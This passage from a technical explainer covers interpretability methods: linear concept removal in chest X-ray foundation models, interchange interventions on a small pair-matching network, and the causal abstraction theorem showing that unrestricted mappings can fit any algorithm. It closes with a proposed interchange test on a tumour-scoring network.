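Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can pick up the wrong feature in this way even when the right feature is enough for perfect accuracy. They also tested removal on one artificial dataset and three tasks with real text. The method destroyed more task information as the correlation between the category and the task increased, until the classifier did no better than chance.

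### Removal on chest X-rays

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a similar kind of removal on six general-purpose networks and 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted whatever part of the activations a linear formula could predict from it. They then trained a new disease classifier on what was left. These are three of the results, averaged over the networks:

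| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe for it | Drop in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Of the three characteristics, the one a probe could read most easily made almost no difference, and the one it had the most trouble reading made the most. How closely a characteristic was associated with the diseases in the hospital's records predicted the size of the drop much better than how well a probe could read it.

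The small drop for race is good evidence that these classifiers can do without a linear encoding of race, but weaker evidence that they weren't using one. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so the new one could have switched to other clues. A small non-linear network could also still predict race from the remaining activations with an AUROC of 0.91, so the removal was incomplete. The larger drop for heart failure is ambiguous too, because heart failure can cause fluid around the lungs, and removing its traces may also remove signs of the disease that the classifier is supposed to find.

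Disease AUROC differed by 0.069 on average between the best and worst racial groups, and removing race hardly changed this. Kim and colleagues conclude that encoding race, using it and performing unequally across racial groups are three separate things. The distinction is convincing, but the 0.069 gap may be partly noise. The difference between the best and worst of several groups is never negative, so chance produces a gap even if the network works equally well for all of them. In Lotfinia and colleagues' classifiers for the same hospital, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of 0.046.

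### Copying a category from one input to another

Removal can leave a network with activations unlike any it normally produces. An interchange intervention avoids some of this by copying values that the network computed for another real input. The steps are:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the network on the source, and record the part of the activations that is supposed to carry the category.
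3. Run the network on the base, but replace that part with the recorded values.
4. Let the network finish its calculation, and note the output.
5. Compare the output with what the candidate scheme predicts for a case with the source's category and everything else from the base.
6. Repeat for many pairs of inputs, and report the share of outputs that match the prediction.

The edits to Othello-GPT's board used a similar but simpler method, taking the new values from a probe's direction instead of from another game.

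A small network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows how it works. The network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, which form two pairs. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one does. Its first layer computes

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), a₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), a₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

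The sum a₁ + a₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and a₃ + a₄ does the same for the second pair. The later layers then compute

score = |(a₁ + a₂) − (a₃ + a₄)| − 0.99(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄),

and the answer is "no" if the score is above zero.

Suppose an assessor thinks that a₁ and a₂ encode the category "the first pair matches". They might instead encode the value of the first number, x₁.

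| Run | Inputs | a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with a₁ and a₂ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.98 | yes |

In the source, the first pair doesn't match. Copying that fact into the base gives two pairs that don't match, so the assessor's scheme predicts "yes". The rival scheme predicts "no", because x₁ is 1 in both inputs and copying it should change nothing. The network outputs "yes". Neither input produced "yes" on its own, so the intervention can't simply have carried over the source's output.

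With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source. The assessor's scheme predicts the answer correctly for all 256, and the rival does so for 128. Copying a part of the network that had no effect would also match the assessor's scheme in 128 cases, because the first pairs of the two inputs often have the same status. The rival's 50% therefore doesn't show that it is half right. An assessor should work out this no-effect baseline before interpreting a score.

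In trained networks, a category rarely has its own activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on a harder version of this task, in which researchers couldn't find any group of activations that carried "the first pair matches". They found the category after rotating the activations, which means describing the same values with a different set of axes. To intervene, the assessor converts the activations to the new axes, swaps some of the coordinates, and converts the result back. A program searches for the rotation that makes the outputs after swapping match the scheme's predictions most often.

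### Any algorithm can fit

If swaps in the network always have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in a simpler algorithm, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. This result concerns what the network does under intervention, not just what a probe can read, but its strength depends on which mappings between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps are acceptable. A rotation is one kind of mapping, but the definition also allows more complex ones.

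Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the mapping, the result is empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs could be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
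4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers is a causal abstraction of the network. Roughly, this is because each input produces a unique pattern of activations. A complicated enough mapping can use that pattern to identify the input, look up what the algorithm would have computed for it, and, after a swap, choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network only outputs the answer.

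By the theorem, an assessor could "show" that an X-ray disease classifier first sorts patients by race and then applies a rule to each group, as long as the two rules together give the classifier's usual answers. With another mapping, the assessor could "show" that the same classifier never uses race, and both demonstrations would pass every swap.

The second and third assumptions may fail in some networks, for example because computers round numbers, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the correct next word is "Juana". The researchers tried to match the model to an algorithm with one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was named first or second. For the mapping, they used a reversible neural network with up to eight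 layers.

They tried this on Pythia language models of several sizes. The mapping matched the algorithm in 100% of swaps even when the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task. These models don't meet the fifth assumption, so the mappings worked in cases that the theorem doesn't cover. The two smallest models never learned the task in training, but the mappings could still align the algorithm with them afterward, though less accurately than before training. Since an untrained model has no method for working out who received the mango, the mapping must have supplied the method.

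### Limiting the mapping

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings did poorly early in training and came close to a perfect match only once the model could do the task. This is much closer to what we'd expect from a measurement of the model. But the restriction works only if networks encode the relevant categories linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no category in a large pretrained language model that needs a non-linear mapping, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. In a small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare two pairs, linear mappings worked much less well at the third layer, while non-linear ones worked almost perfectly at every layer. An assessor who allowed only linear mappings might conclude that the network had stopped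 using the category by the third layer, and couldn't tell from the linear results whether that was true. Linear mappings aren't completely reliable either, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

Assessors can also compare the trained network with an untrained copy, as with probes. If a mapping scores 100% on the trained network and 55% on the untrained copy, training probably produced most of what the mapping found. This assumes that the mapping itself contributes about equally to both scores. It may not, because training can make activations easier or harder for a mapping to work with, as the lower scores of the small trained Pythia models suggest. If both networks score 100%, the comparison provides no evidence that the trained network uses the category, but doesn't rule it out.

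An assessor can also report how complicated the mapping has to be. In the largest Pythia model, a mapping with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Mappings with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training. It seems reasonable to say that the model's activations had by then become organised in a way that fits the algorithm. This assumes that a simple mapping reflects how the network works, and that there is a fair way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that no principled way exists. If a linear mapping scores 85% and a two-layer mapping scores 99%, the scores alone don't show which to believe. Goodman's riddle raised the same difficulty, since what counts as simple depends on the terms one starts with.

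Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unlimited mappings, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it in a minimal sense. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances, and most of these mappings wouldn't. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. A mapping they tested failed on names it hadn't been trained on. If it had found the model's own way of tracking who gave the mango, it should have worked for new names too.

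Of the four replies, this one seems the most useful to an assessor, because it replaces a judgement about simplicity with a test that the mapping can fail. But it assumes the assessor can choose new inputs that differ in the right way. New sentences with the same names wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the mappings generalised to those. For an X-ray classifier, new patients from the same hospital may be just as uninformative, and X-rays from another hospital would be a harder test.

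### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a sensible limit, more than one algorithm may still fit the network. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can fit the same network.

The task with two pairs shows how this can happen. It involves three yes-or-no facts: whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and what the final answer is. Any two of these determine the third. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits for the task. One computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The other computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four numbers. No single part of the second circuit records whether the second pair matches, but an assessor can calculate this from the two facts it does record. With a suitable mapping, the assessor can describe the second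 circuit as if it were the first, and every intervention will have the predicted result.

Allowing only linear mappings would separate these two circuits. If we write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, each fact is the product of the other two, and a linear mapping can't multiply those two. Linear probes struggled to read black and white from Othello-GPT for the same reason. With non-linear mappings, the network's activations fit both black and white and "mine" and "yours", so the evidence that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours" instead depends on preferring linear mappings.

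A linear limit doesn't help when two categories nearly always occur together, because one direction in the activations may represent both. The assessor then has to find inputs that belong to one category but not the other.

### An interchange test for the tumour network

The network that scores bowel tumours for BRAF mutations would be a good candidate for this test. The assessor could first look for a linear mapping that picks out MSI. To keep the mapping from also picking up BRAF mutation, they could fit it to equal numbers of tumours from each of the four combinations of MSI and BRAF status. The smallest group has 39 tumours, so a balanced set can contain at most 156, and some from each group should be held out of the fitting for the swaps.

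The informative swaps copy the MSI part from a source tumour with only MSI into a base tumour with neither MSI nor a BRAF mutation. Since neither tumour has the mutation, the BRAF score should stay the same if it depends only on an encoding of the mutation, but rise if it depends on MSI.

Suppose the average BRAF score is 0.15 for the base tumours and 0.55 for the source tumours, and that copying the MSI part raises the base tumours' average to 0.50. The copied part then accounts for 0.35 of the 0.40 difference. The assessor should also try copying a random part of the same size, and the MSI part from other tumours without MSI. If both leave the average near 0.15, the rise probably isn't just a side effect of copying. The mapping should also work on slides from a hospital whose data weren't used to fit it.

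A rise to 0.50 would also be expected if the network responds to immune cells, which are common in tumours with MSI, rather than to MSI itself. The assessor could test this by copying from tumours that have MSI but few immune cells. If the score no longer rises, the part that seemed to encode MSI probably encodes immune cells.
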